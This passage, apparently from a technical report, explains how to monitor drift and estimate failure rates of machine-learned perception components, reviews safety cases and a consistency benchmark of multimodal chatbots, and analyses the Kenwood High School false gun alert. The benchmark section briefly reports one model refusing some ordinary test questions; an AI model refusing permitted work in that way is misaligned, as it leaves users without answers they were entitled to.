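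Makers can also track the model's average confidence, but this can be misleading. It would have misled EPixel, whose image-tagging service grew more confident even where it became less accurate. Makers can also run a second model on the same inputs and watch for growing disagreement, though this takes more computing and misses errors that both models make.

A newer approach estimates performance directly. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a monitor trained on labelled pictures that have been altered in ways that keep the labels valid. The unchanged detector processes these pictures, and the monitor learns to predict from its internal response how many objects it finds at each confidence threshold. The monitor can then estimate these numbers for new pictures without labels. The estimates will probably be less reliable in conditions that differ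 from all the alterations used in training.

When correct answers arrive later, developers can check whether the model's confidence scores still match how often it is right, since a model that was well calibrated at release can lose its calibration when conditions change. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) applies this check to image classifiers.

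Naveed and colleagues found that the informal sources mention declining performance and drift as reasons for monitoring about twice as often as academic papers do. The informal sources also put more emphasis on response times and the number of requests handled, and less on safety. Only one of the 136 publications describes monitoring the effect on the business, such as whether customers keep using the product. These counts show what people write about and what monitoring tools offer, which may differ from what companies do.

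There is little evidence of how well these methods work in practice, because only about 13% of the publications report an evaluation in industry or with practitioners. Many methods also require engineers to set alarm thresholds by hand, and only one publication aims to prevent alert fatigue, in which people start ignoring alarms because there are too many.

Products that keep data on the customer's device are even harder to monitor. A phone could calculate drift statistics and send only totals to the maker, but even that would require the customer to accept some reporting. With a feature like Google's blurring, which is meant to send nothing back, a drop in accuracy could go unnoticed until users complained or Google tested the model again.

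## How is the failure rate of a learned component established?

A maker that receives no data from customers' phones has to use tests to find out how often its model fails. The usual test result is accuracy on a labelled collection of pictures, which helps a developer choose between two models but is not a failure rate for the product. The collection may contain far more or far fewer difficult pictures than customers take. All mistakes also lower accuracy equally, although mistaking a red traffic light for green could kill someone, while mistaking green for red only causes a delay. Finally, accuracy is measured per picture, while a driver cares about how often the model fails per hour or journey.

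### Failures per input, per hour and per mission

The failure rate per input is the chance that the model will be wrong on the next input it receives in actual use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call it the probability of misclassification per random input. Multiplying it by the number of inputs per hour gives the failures per hour. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a model that is 99.99% accurate makes about 11 errors an hour.

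The failure rate per mission is the chance that a whole task, such as a drive or a landing, goes wrong because of the model. It depends on both the number of errors and their timing. If the 11 wrong frames are spread out, they will probably have no effect on a car that stores the road signs it has detected. If they occur in a row, the model is wrong for more than a third of a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 5 metres.

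Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a fixed model repeats its errors on the same input. Neighbouring frames are nearly the same input, so errors tend to occur in a row.

In Pai's example, an aircraft system warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss 0.0004 signs per flight. An aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 0.0002 per sign. The detector receives 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if enough of them produce a detection.

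Suppose the system must detect a sign in at least six of 12 images. If errors in the images were independent, the detector could miss the sign in 12% of images and the system would still miss about 0.016% of signs, which is within the 0.02% limit. If the detector instead either sees a given sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, it can miss no more than 0.02% of images. The permitted miss rate differs by a factor of 600, depending only on how the errors cluster. A tester can avoid guessing how they cluster by counting each whole approach to a sign as a single trial.

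### How many trials it takes

Suppose a component fails in a share $p$ of independent trials. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough trials to make this chance 5% or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If the tester allows one failure, the chance that a component with failure rate $p$ passes a test of $n$ trials rises to $(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1}$, so keeping that chance at 5% takes more trials.

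| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 30,000 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 47,400 gives the component two chances to pass. A component whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

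A component that meets its target can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A maker therefore needs either a component far better than its target or a budget for a longer test.

A camera records thirty thousand frames in 17 minutes, but 17 minutes of one drive might contain only a few dozen independent situations. For Pai's limit of 0.0002 per sign, the test would need about 15,000 separate approaches, or 7,500 flights. A limit of 0.001 failures per flight hour would require about 3,000 hours without a failure. The trials also have to represent actual use, because 15,000 approaches in clear weather would not measure the failure rate in fog.

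Earlier evidence can reduce this burden. In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor starts with a justified belief about the failure rate and updates it with the new results. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), earlier data can support this starting belief if they come from the same classifier, in the same configuration and the same kind of conditions. Retraining the model weakens the earlier evidence. The paper also notes that even the best car perception systems have repeatedly made some errors in large evaluations, so an assessor has little reason to assume at the start that a new one makes none.

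### Weighting by how often each condition occurs

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. If inputs of kind $i$ make up a share $\mathrm{Op}_i$ of the total and the model fails on a share $\lambda_i$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

The table shows the overall failure rate of an example detector that performs well by day, worse on rainy nights, and badly when the sun is low. It compares the market where the maker developed the detector with a new market that has more rain and more low sun.

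| Condition | Failure rate | Share of use, first market | Contribution | Share of use, new market | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.0001 | 80% | 0.00008 | 60% | 0.00006 |
| Night rain | 0.001 | 15% | 0.00015 | 25% | 0.00025 |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 5% | 0.00050 | 15% | 0.00150 |
| Total | | | 0.00073 | | 0.00181 |

In the first market, low sun accounts for 5% of use but about two-thirds of the failures. Halving the failure rate in low sun would lower the overall rate to 0.00048, while eliminating every daytime failure would lower it only to 0.00065. In the new market, the same model fails two and a half times as often. A test set with equal numbers of pictures from the three conditions would give a failure rate of 0.0037, which is wrong for both markets.

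The formula also lets a maker test more efficiently, by testing each condition separately and applying the weights afterwards. Showing that the failure rate in low sun is below 0.01 takes about 300 low-sun trials without a failure. A random sample of actual use would need about 6,000 trials to include that many. The result of testing separately depends on having the right weights. If low sun makes up 6% of use in the first market instead of 5%, and day use falls to match, the total rises by about 14%.

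Makers often don't know these weights well. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that usage records can contain few examples of important tasks, that privacy limits what a maker may collect, and that user feedback may not be representative. It cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older language model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a customer's tasks were like the first test and 20% like the second, about 84% of the answers would be correct. With those proportions reversed, about 62% would be.

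A maker entering a new market can also check whether its old test results still apply there. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use two probabilities to do this. From runs in the original environment, they estimate a range for how often the vision model makes each kind of error, then calculate the worst-case chance that a whole run ends unsafely. With data from the new environment, they calculate how likely it is that the error rates there fall within the same ranges. The result might be 90% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. They tested the method only on two simple tasks, following waypoints and driving a simulated car up a hill, but it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

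### Testing around each picture

The three conditions in the example are very broad, and a model can fail on one low-sun picture and succeed on another that looks almost the same. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs much more finely, into small neighbourhoods of nearly identical inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into neighbourhoods small enough that everything in one has the same right answer. The researchers set the size from the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.
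2. Estimate from collected data how often actual inputs fall in each neighbourhood.
3. Run the model on random inputs from each neighbourhood and count the wrong answers.
4. Multiply each neighbourhood's failure rate by its frequency, add up the results, and calculate an upper bound that allows for the uncertainty in the estimates.

They first tried it on a set of points in a square, from a problem posed by Siemens Mobility, and on two similar sets of their own. The Siemens square had 62,500 neighbourhoods.

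| Data | Error on an ordinary test set | Failure rate, all neighbourhoods equal | Failure rate, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

The weights raised the failure rate for the Siemens problem by more than half, because the model made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most of the inputs were.

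The weighted estimates are lower than the ordinary test errors, nearly ten times lower for the sparse data. If the test points came from the same distribution as actual use, the two should roughly agree, because the test error would estimate the failure rate directly. A likely reason for the gap is how the method handles neighbourhoods without labelled data. It assumes the model's most common answer there is right, so it counts consistent errors as correct answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very poorly in some regions. Images taken in low sun could be such a region for a car's detector.

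The upper bounds are also doubtful. For the Siemens problem, the researchers report a bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, but the reported bound matches adding 1.96 times the listed variance without taking the square root. If the listed variance is correct, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images have far too many possible neighbourhoods to test them all, so the researchers compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the frequencies from those numbers, and tested a random sample of neighbourhoods. On the small CIFAR-10 images, each neighbourhood took 6.74 seconds to test, so 1,000 would take nearly two hours.

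Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate on CIFAR-10, even though it nearly doubled the ordinary test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%. The estimate covers slightly altered versions of each picture as well as the original, and the retrained model handled the altered versions much better. This result could mislead a maker whose customers mostly send unaltered pictures. On a wheeled robot that read traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the product less reliable overall.

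The whole method depends on seven assumptions:

- Real inputs with different right answers always differ by some minimum distance, and existing data are enough to estimate it.
- The collected data represent actual use.
- Everything in one neighbourhood has the same right answer.
- The model does better than random guessing in every neighbourhood.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a neighbourhood.
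- The estimates of frequency and failure rate are independent of each other.
- For pictures, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of neighbourhoods.

Dong and colleagues concede that the second assumption often fails, because developers collect balanced training data, and that the independence of the estimates is hard to justify. They doubt that any equally rigorous method for learned software could rely on weaker assumptions.

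### Counting successes and failures by situation

A simpler approach keeps the broad conditions but is explicit about how little a maker may know about some of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a product's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate count of successes $r$ and failures $s$ for each. The estimated success rate $E$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

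$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

These formulas apply to the method's default settings. With no data, $E$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 1. Each observation moves the estimate and reduces the uncertainty. If the software cannot determine with certainty which situation it is in, it divides the observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if a failure occurs when the probability of rain is 80%, the software adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

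The researchers trained a recent detector, YOLOv12-Large, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled images from car cameras, and measured how many of the people in the validation images it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
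| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall success rate looks precise because it is based on nearly 25,000 people, but the rate in fog is much lower. The fog figure is based on only 22 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%. Even 44% is far below the rate in clear daylight, so more data would probably confirm the weakness. However, the calculation treats the 22 people as independent trials, and several of them may have been in the same picture. Herd and colleagues recommend more testing in fog or restricting the product's use in it.

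Recombining the situations gave the same estimated success rate, 65.3%, because their frequencies came from the same images. The combined estimate had 21 times as much uncertainty as the simple total because it allowed for poorly tested situations and for doubt about how often each one occurs. A maker could estimate the success rate in a new market by using that market's frequencies instead, without repeating the tests.

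Herd and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, and after 5,000 cycles its estimates were close to the true rates. The method assumes each situation's failure rate is constant, so it would give too much weight to old observations if the model or the road changed. It also counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as a nearby one in full view, although missing the nearby person is more dangerous.

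Defining situations in more detail would help with that, but the number of situations grows very quickly. Ten properties with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. For example, the detector encountered only one truck in fog at night and missed it. Its observed success rate there is zero, but the formula gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. That is hardly an estimate, and an engineer would learn from it mainly that this situation needs testing.

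### Right once and right every time

Multimodal chatbots add another source of variation, since their answers can differ between tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such models are right every time. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, such as counting similar objects in differently arranged pictures. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times.

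Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. If a model gets one question right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four tries chosen from those six are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

If five of six answers to a question are correct, its ordinary score is 83%, but its score on this measure is only 5/15, or 33%. The group's score is the product of the results for the four questions.

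| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points on a single try to 29.4 points when every try had to be right. About 4.4 points of that came from Opus refusing to answer some questions.

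These results also show that GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it tended to get wrong repeatedly. If every try were independent, its 97.8% success rate would give only a 70% chance of 16 correct answers, well below the 92.4% it achieved. Between the variants in a group, however, errors were nearly independent, so a maker who tests one version of a task learns less about similar versions than they might expect.

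Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, while 58% of the questions included a picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the visual share at 72%. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

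None of these percentages is a product failure rate. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrongly, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer errors. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups correctly, a lower share than the best models achieved on a single try, so the comparison with people is less one-sided than the test's name suggests. A shop that replaces a human checker with one of these models might therefore see fewer mistakes overall, but more in counting objects and reading positions, which people found relatively easy.

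### How a safety case uses the figures

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Its main claim might be that an underwater robot keeps a safe distance from the pipelines it inspects. Dong and colleagues use this example and work down from the claim to the model.

Engineers first look for hazards by asking what would happen if the data passing between two components were late, wrong or missing. For example, if an underwater robot's perception model mislabels a camera image, the robot could go off course and hit a pipeline. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would lead to the collision. They choose an acceptable collision rate and use the tree to divide it among the components. The model's share becomes the target it has to meet in testing.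 Dong and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable rate on how often human divers and remote operators cause such accidents, but they found little data on this.

A fault tree can give the wrong failure rate if two components fail for the same reason. The detector described earlier has a failure rate of 0.00073. Adding a runtime monitor that misses 10% of the detector's errors in every condition would reduce the rate of unnoticed errors to 0.000073. If the monitor uses the same camera and misses half of the errors in low sun, but still 10% of the others, the rate is 0.000273, nearly four times as high. The safety case therefore needs the monitor's results for each condition in which the detector fails.

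Each assumption behind a figure also needs evidence. An engineer who uses a weighted failure rate has to show that the weights match actual use, that the test labels are right, and that the tested version is the one the maker ships. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes AMLAS, a framework with templates for such arguments about learned components. The paper also writes the argument for an object detector in a formal notation, so that software can calculate the confidence in each claim from the evidence.

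Aviation has traditionally kept software out of these calculations. Pai explains that the guidance for conventional aircraft software deliberately avoids failure probabilities and requires a stricter development process for more dangerous functions. Pai expects learned components to need both this process and a numerical target. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a report by specialists from the aircraft, railway and car industries, lists probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges for certifying such components. The report leaves out cybersecurity.

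### An attacker does not follow the profile

Operational profiles describe the inputs that customers and the weather produce, so they do not account for an attacker who searches for inputs on which the model fails. An image that would occur by chance once in a billion years adds almost nothing to the weighted failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not cover unanticipated adversarial conditions.

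One reply is to treat attacks as another row in the profile. If attacks make up one input in 10,000 and succeed 70% of the time, they raise the detector's failure rate from 0.00073 to about 0.0008. If they make up 1% of inputs, the rate is about 0.0077, more than ten times the original. This calculation is useful for planning, and Raff and colleagues reason similarly about when a robust model is worth using. But unlike the share of rainy nights, the share of attacks isn't stable. Once an attack works, more people will probably use it, so last year's frequency may be a poor guide to next year's.

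Another reply, from Dong and colleagues, is to measure what share of the slightly altered versions of each picture fool the model. They argue that every application accepts some risk, so a maker needs only to show that this share is small enough. That is reasonable for accidental changes such as camera noise, but much weaker against an attacker, who can use a gradient to find alterations that random sampling would almost always miss.

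Formal verification proves, without sampling, that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given picture. Dong and colleagues note that the classic methods work poorly on large models and inputs. A proof for small changes in colour also wouldn't cover a sticker on a sign.

If strangers can choose a product's input, its safety case should report the failure rate in ordinary use separately from the success rate of the best attack testers found. It should also state what the testers knew about the model and how long they tried. The attack success rate is only a lower limit, since a better attacker may succeed more often. If it is too uncertain to rely on, engineers can assume that every attack on the model succeeds and limit the damage elsewhere in the system. For example, a shop can use ordinary code to cap the refunds its chatbot gives.

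## What happens when a false alarm reaches people?

The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. A user can tap to remove a blur that software put on an image by mistake, but if a gun detector wrongly flags a teenager, armed police may come, and correcting the error later can't undo that.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The school's cameras were connected to Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that scans video for visible firearms. The software flagged Allen as possibly holding one.

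According to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026), when the model's score passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff normally review the images before the school district receives them. District officials then decide whether to involve the police. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police.

| Time | Link in the chain | What happened |
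|---|---|---|
| By 7:04 p.m. | Camera and model | The model flagged a possible gun |
| 7:04 | Omnilert's reviewers | They forwarded the alert to school officials and police personnel |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison | They reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | Principal | Reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school |
| After 7:17 | School's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
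| 7:23 | Police | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers drew their guns and searched Allen, but found no weapon. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated and published a report in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the report concluded that the model had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, and not to the bag alone. A company spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

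Other details are still allegations in a lawsuit that the four students filed on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that eight officers, several with guns drawn, forced all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer allegedly explained, "It's the Omnilert." The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

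Government Technology reported that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said its system had responded as designed. The district's superintendent also said the program "did what it was supposed to do". That is a fair description of the model if it is meant to flag possible guns for people who can reject the alerts, since district staff rejected this one. But the product also includes the messages sent to people about an alert and its cancellation, and those did not work well enough.

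### Where the cancellation got lost

The principal received the alert as a text message, followed its link to the video, and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came in another text. According to The Banner, the Inspector General found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could miss the second text. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

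The principal's report started a police response that cancelling the alert in Omnilert could no longer stop. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. A screenshot does not update when someone cancels the alert. The officer then phoned the precinct, so the warning had passed through two more people without news of the cancellation. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the Inspector General's warning that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

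Some people in the police department already knew the alert was false. The department's liaison had helped cancel it, and 10 of the 15 people who received it worked for the department. But according to the complaint, the officers who went to the school had not seen the cancellation, although 17 minutes had passed.

The district says principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", while its safety office decides whether to call the police. This was risky, because few principals would treat a picture of an apparent gun at their own school as background information. The district told investigators it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the Inspector General could not verify this because the district had no attendance logs.

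The complaint goes further, alleging that officials had "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The published findings support the narrower criticism that the district had a procedure, but one that allowed a cancelled alert to reach police as an active threat. The district accepted the Inspector General's recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that November.

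The Inspector General found no racial bias and noted that the software detects objects and does not consider a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part and has questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The software's design doesn't rule out racial bias, because a model that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for example if it handles dark skin poorly in dim light. Comparing how often it falsely flags people of different groups under similar conditions would be a better test of the software, but it would not show whether the principal would have treated white students differently.

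### Rare guns and thousands of cameras

As with rare sensitive pictures, even an accurate gun detector will produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a district has 7,000 cameras and each produces one false alert every 1,000 days. The district would get seven false alerts a day, or 2,555 a year. If one real gun appeared each year and the model detected it, fewer than one alert in 2,500 would be true. These figures are hypothetical, but Baltimore County's school district says it has more than 7,000 cameras, and the Inspector General counted 9,500.

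The general formula is

$$\text{share of alerts that are true} = \frac{gs}{gs + 365\,Cf}$$

where $g$ is the number of guns that appear on camera each year, $s$ the share the model detects, $C$ the number of cameras, and $f$ the number of false alerts per camera per day. A model with a tenth as many false alerts would still be wrong 256 times for each real gun. If the model checks one image per second, the original rate already means only one false alert in 86 million images. Adding cameras in places where guns almost never appear increases $C$ but hardly changes $g$, so it makes the average alert less believable.

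Human review can change these proportions greatly. The table continues the example with two stages of review, assuming that reviewers never dismiss a real gun.

| Stage | False alerts per year | True alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2,555 | 1 in 2,556 |
| After company reviewers dismiss 96% of false alerts | 102 | 1 in 103 |
| After district staff cancel 99% of the rest | 1 | 1 in 2 |

These review rates are close to those reported for Baltimore County. Matthews writes that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required notifying the police. So the police needed to be notified about fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags. The Banner puts the number of forwarded alerts in the thousands. Even 2,000 forwarded alerts would imply about 50,000 original flags over the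 two years, or nearly 70 a day, ten times as many as in the example.

The complaint alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the Inspector General's figures do not quite show this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that flags a realistic toy gun has arguably worked correctly, even if nobody needs to call the police.

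### What human review costs

The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report to the state legislature, concludes that a person must verify every alert because none of the available systems is fully accurate. Review took district staff one to two minutes at Kenwood, which is quick, but even that delay could matter if someone has a gun.

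False alarms also take people's attention. If 15 people each spent a minute on all 2,555 false alerts in the example, they would spend about 640 hours a year in total. If company reviewers screened the alerts first, the 15 people would spend about 26 hours, but the reviewers would still have to look at every alert. Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year for this monitoring service, according to Matthews.

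Reviewers can also dismiss a real gun. If reviewers at each of two stages wrongly dismiss 5% of real guns, the police never hear about roughly 10% of the guns the model found. A district would have difficulty noticing this from its records, because a reviewer in the example who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 2,555 times out of 2,556. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, a district could occasionally insert staged alerts that show a gun, as long as they cannot reach the police by mistake.

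Review does not stop every false alert either. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reported that staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon. If staff followed the district's procedure, someone had reviewed and validated the alert. In that case there was no cancellation to send, so a better way of sending cancellations would not have helped.

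### A trial that stopped a release

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a weapons detector and switched it off in 2026 instead of making it the school's main security system. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes the product, Wi-AI, which was made by CurvePoint, a Carnegie Mellon University spinout. Instead of cameras, it uses sensors near the entrances to measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and a model looks for patterns it associates with concealed weapons.

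The model often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the result was nowhere near that. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The district will get its money back and will continue to use its older walk-through detector.

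Even 95% accuracy might have been too low. If 2,000 students enter a school each morning and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, staff have to handle 100 false alarms. That could be manageable if each alarm leads to a quick look in a bag, but not if it leads to a call to the police. Accuracy is also a poor target when weapons are rare, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be well over 99% accurate.

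Other buyers could copy several features of the trial. The school had a numerical target, however imperfect, and still had its old detector to rely on. The refund also meant it didn't have to keep using a poor product to justify the expense.

### What such systems can find, and what a buyer should ask

Omnilert argues that a camera can spot a visible gun before anyone fires it, giving schools more time to respond. Such systems sometimes find real weapons. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI system in one district identified six real firearms. The Baltimore County agencies also showed examples to councilman Julian Jones, who had demanded a review after the Kenwood incident. He said that in these cases Omnilert had provided information that "helped prevent bad outcomes".

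Seven of Maryland's 24 school districts told the Maryland Center for School Safety that weapon detection had made their schools safer, and some described a strong deterrent effect. These reports covered all kinds of detectors, including metal detectors, and only four districts used AI with cameras. The centre found no definitive research showing that such systems reduce incidents.

Detectors can also miss guns. In January 2025, a 17-year-old killed a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. An injured student sued Omnilert and its installer in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. According to Matthews, the plaintiff also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit detection. No court has established that these allegations are true.

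Six firearms found is therefore an incomplete measure of a product's value. A buyer would also need to know:

- how many false alerts each camera produces per day, before and after human review, at the threshold the buyer will use;
- what share of visible guns the system detects at different distances and in different light, and what share survives review;
- how long it takes to confirm or cancel an alert;
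- how past alerts ended, with real guns, replicas and harmless objects counted separately;
- how often the system falsely flags people of different groups.

A short trial gives only a rough estimate of the false alert rate. If 100 cameras produce three false alerts in 30 days, the best estimate is one per camera every 1,000 days. With so few alerts, the true rate across 7,000 cameras could plausibly be anything from about one to 20 a day. The trial cameras would also need to cover the same kinds of places and lighting as the rest of the network.

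Real guns are too rare for a trial to measure how many the system misses, so testers have to stage tests with unloaded or replica weapons. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 5% of guns, they need 59 independent tests without a miss. Some of these should have the gun half-hidden by a sleeve or in poor light.

The price also depends on the number of cameras. Maryland districts reported paying $100 to $300 per camera per year for licences, with human monitoring usually extra. A buyer could save money and reduce false alerts by covering only the entrances and other places where a visible gun is most likely, but the system would not detect guns elsewhere.

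### Designing an alert for the people who receive it

A cancellation should change the original alert so that anyone who opens the message, its link or the video sees that the alert is no longer active. The Inspector General made a similar recommendation, asking the district to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. An app still can't correct a screenshot or a phone call. The Lawyers' Committee therefore recommends that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. At Kenwood, that check could have stopped the police response even after the principal's mistake, if the dispatcher knew the report came from Omnilert.

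A more thorough remedy is to send unreviewed alerts only to the people who decide on them. The principal would then never have received the Kenwood alert, because staff cancelled it within two minutes. But if the gun had been real, the principal would have learned of it up to two minutes later. To limit this delay, the system could send everyone the alert, marked as unreviewed, if nobody decides in time. The Maryland Center for School Safety notes that districts alert several people for redundancy, in case one misses an alert. Each extra recipient could also miss a cancellation, though, and the Inspector General asked the district to reconsider how many people it notifies.

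Recipients also need to know how uncertain an alert is. According to the complaint, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. If that score were calibrated, nine in ten alerts like it would involve a gun, yet fewer than 1% of the alerts the district received required police. Both figures could be right if such high scores are uncommon, but a principal who sees only "90%" can't tell whether the score is calibrated. Alerts would be much more useful if they included the share of similar past alerts that turned out to be guns and whether a person has confirmed the current one. Officers should get the same information, because they may approach a suspected gunman differently if they know the only evidence is an unconfirmed computer alert.

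Training has to cover what to do when an alert and a cancellation seem to conflict, and the district needs to record who has completed it. The Inspector General recommended regular joint sessions for school executives and police. Maryland districts report that weapon-detector training lasts between an hour and a day. That may be enough to learn the controls, but it leaves little time to practice responding to a confusing alert after school hours.

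Finally, one named person on each shift should decide whether an alert becomes a call to the police, with a deputy who takes over if that person doesn't answer. The Lawyers' Committee also recommends that nobody override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. That rule makes sense for someone who has seen only the same pictures as the reviewers, but a teacher who has seen a gun in the corridor needs to be able to call the police immediately, whatever the software has reported.

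## What does the law require of the maker?

In the European Union, three laws apply to the maker of a perception model at different times. The AI Act sets requirements that certain products must meet before sale. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products to handle security flaws and report some of them. The revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for a perception model. The United States regulates such products mostly sector by sector.

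### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15 sets the AI Act's rules on errors and attacks, and it applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text of the article's five paragraphs.

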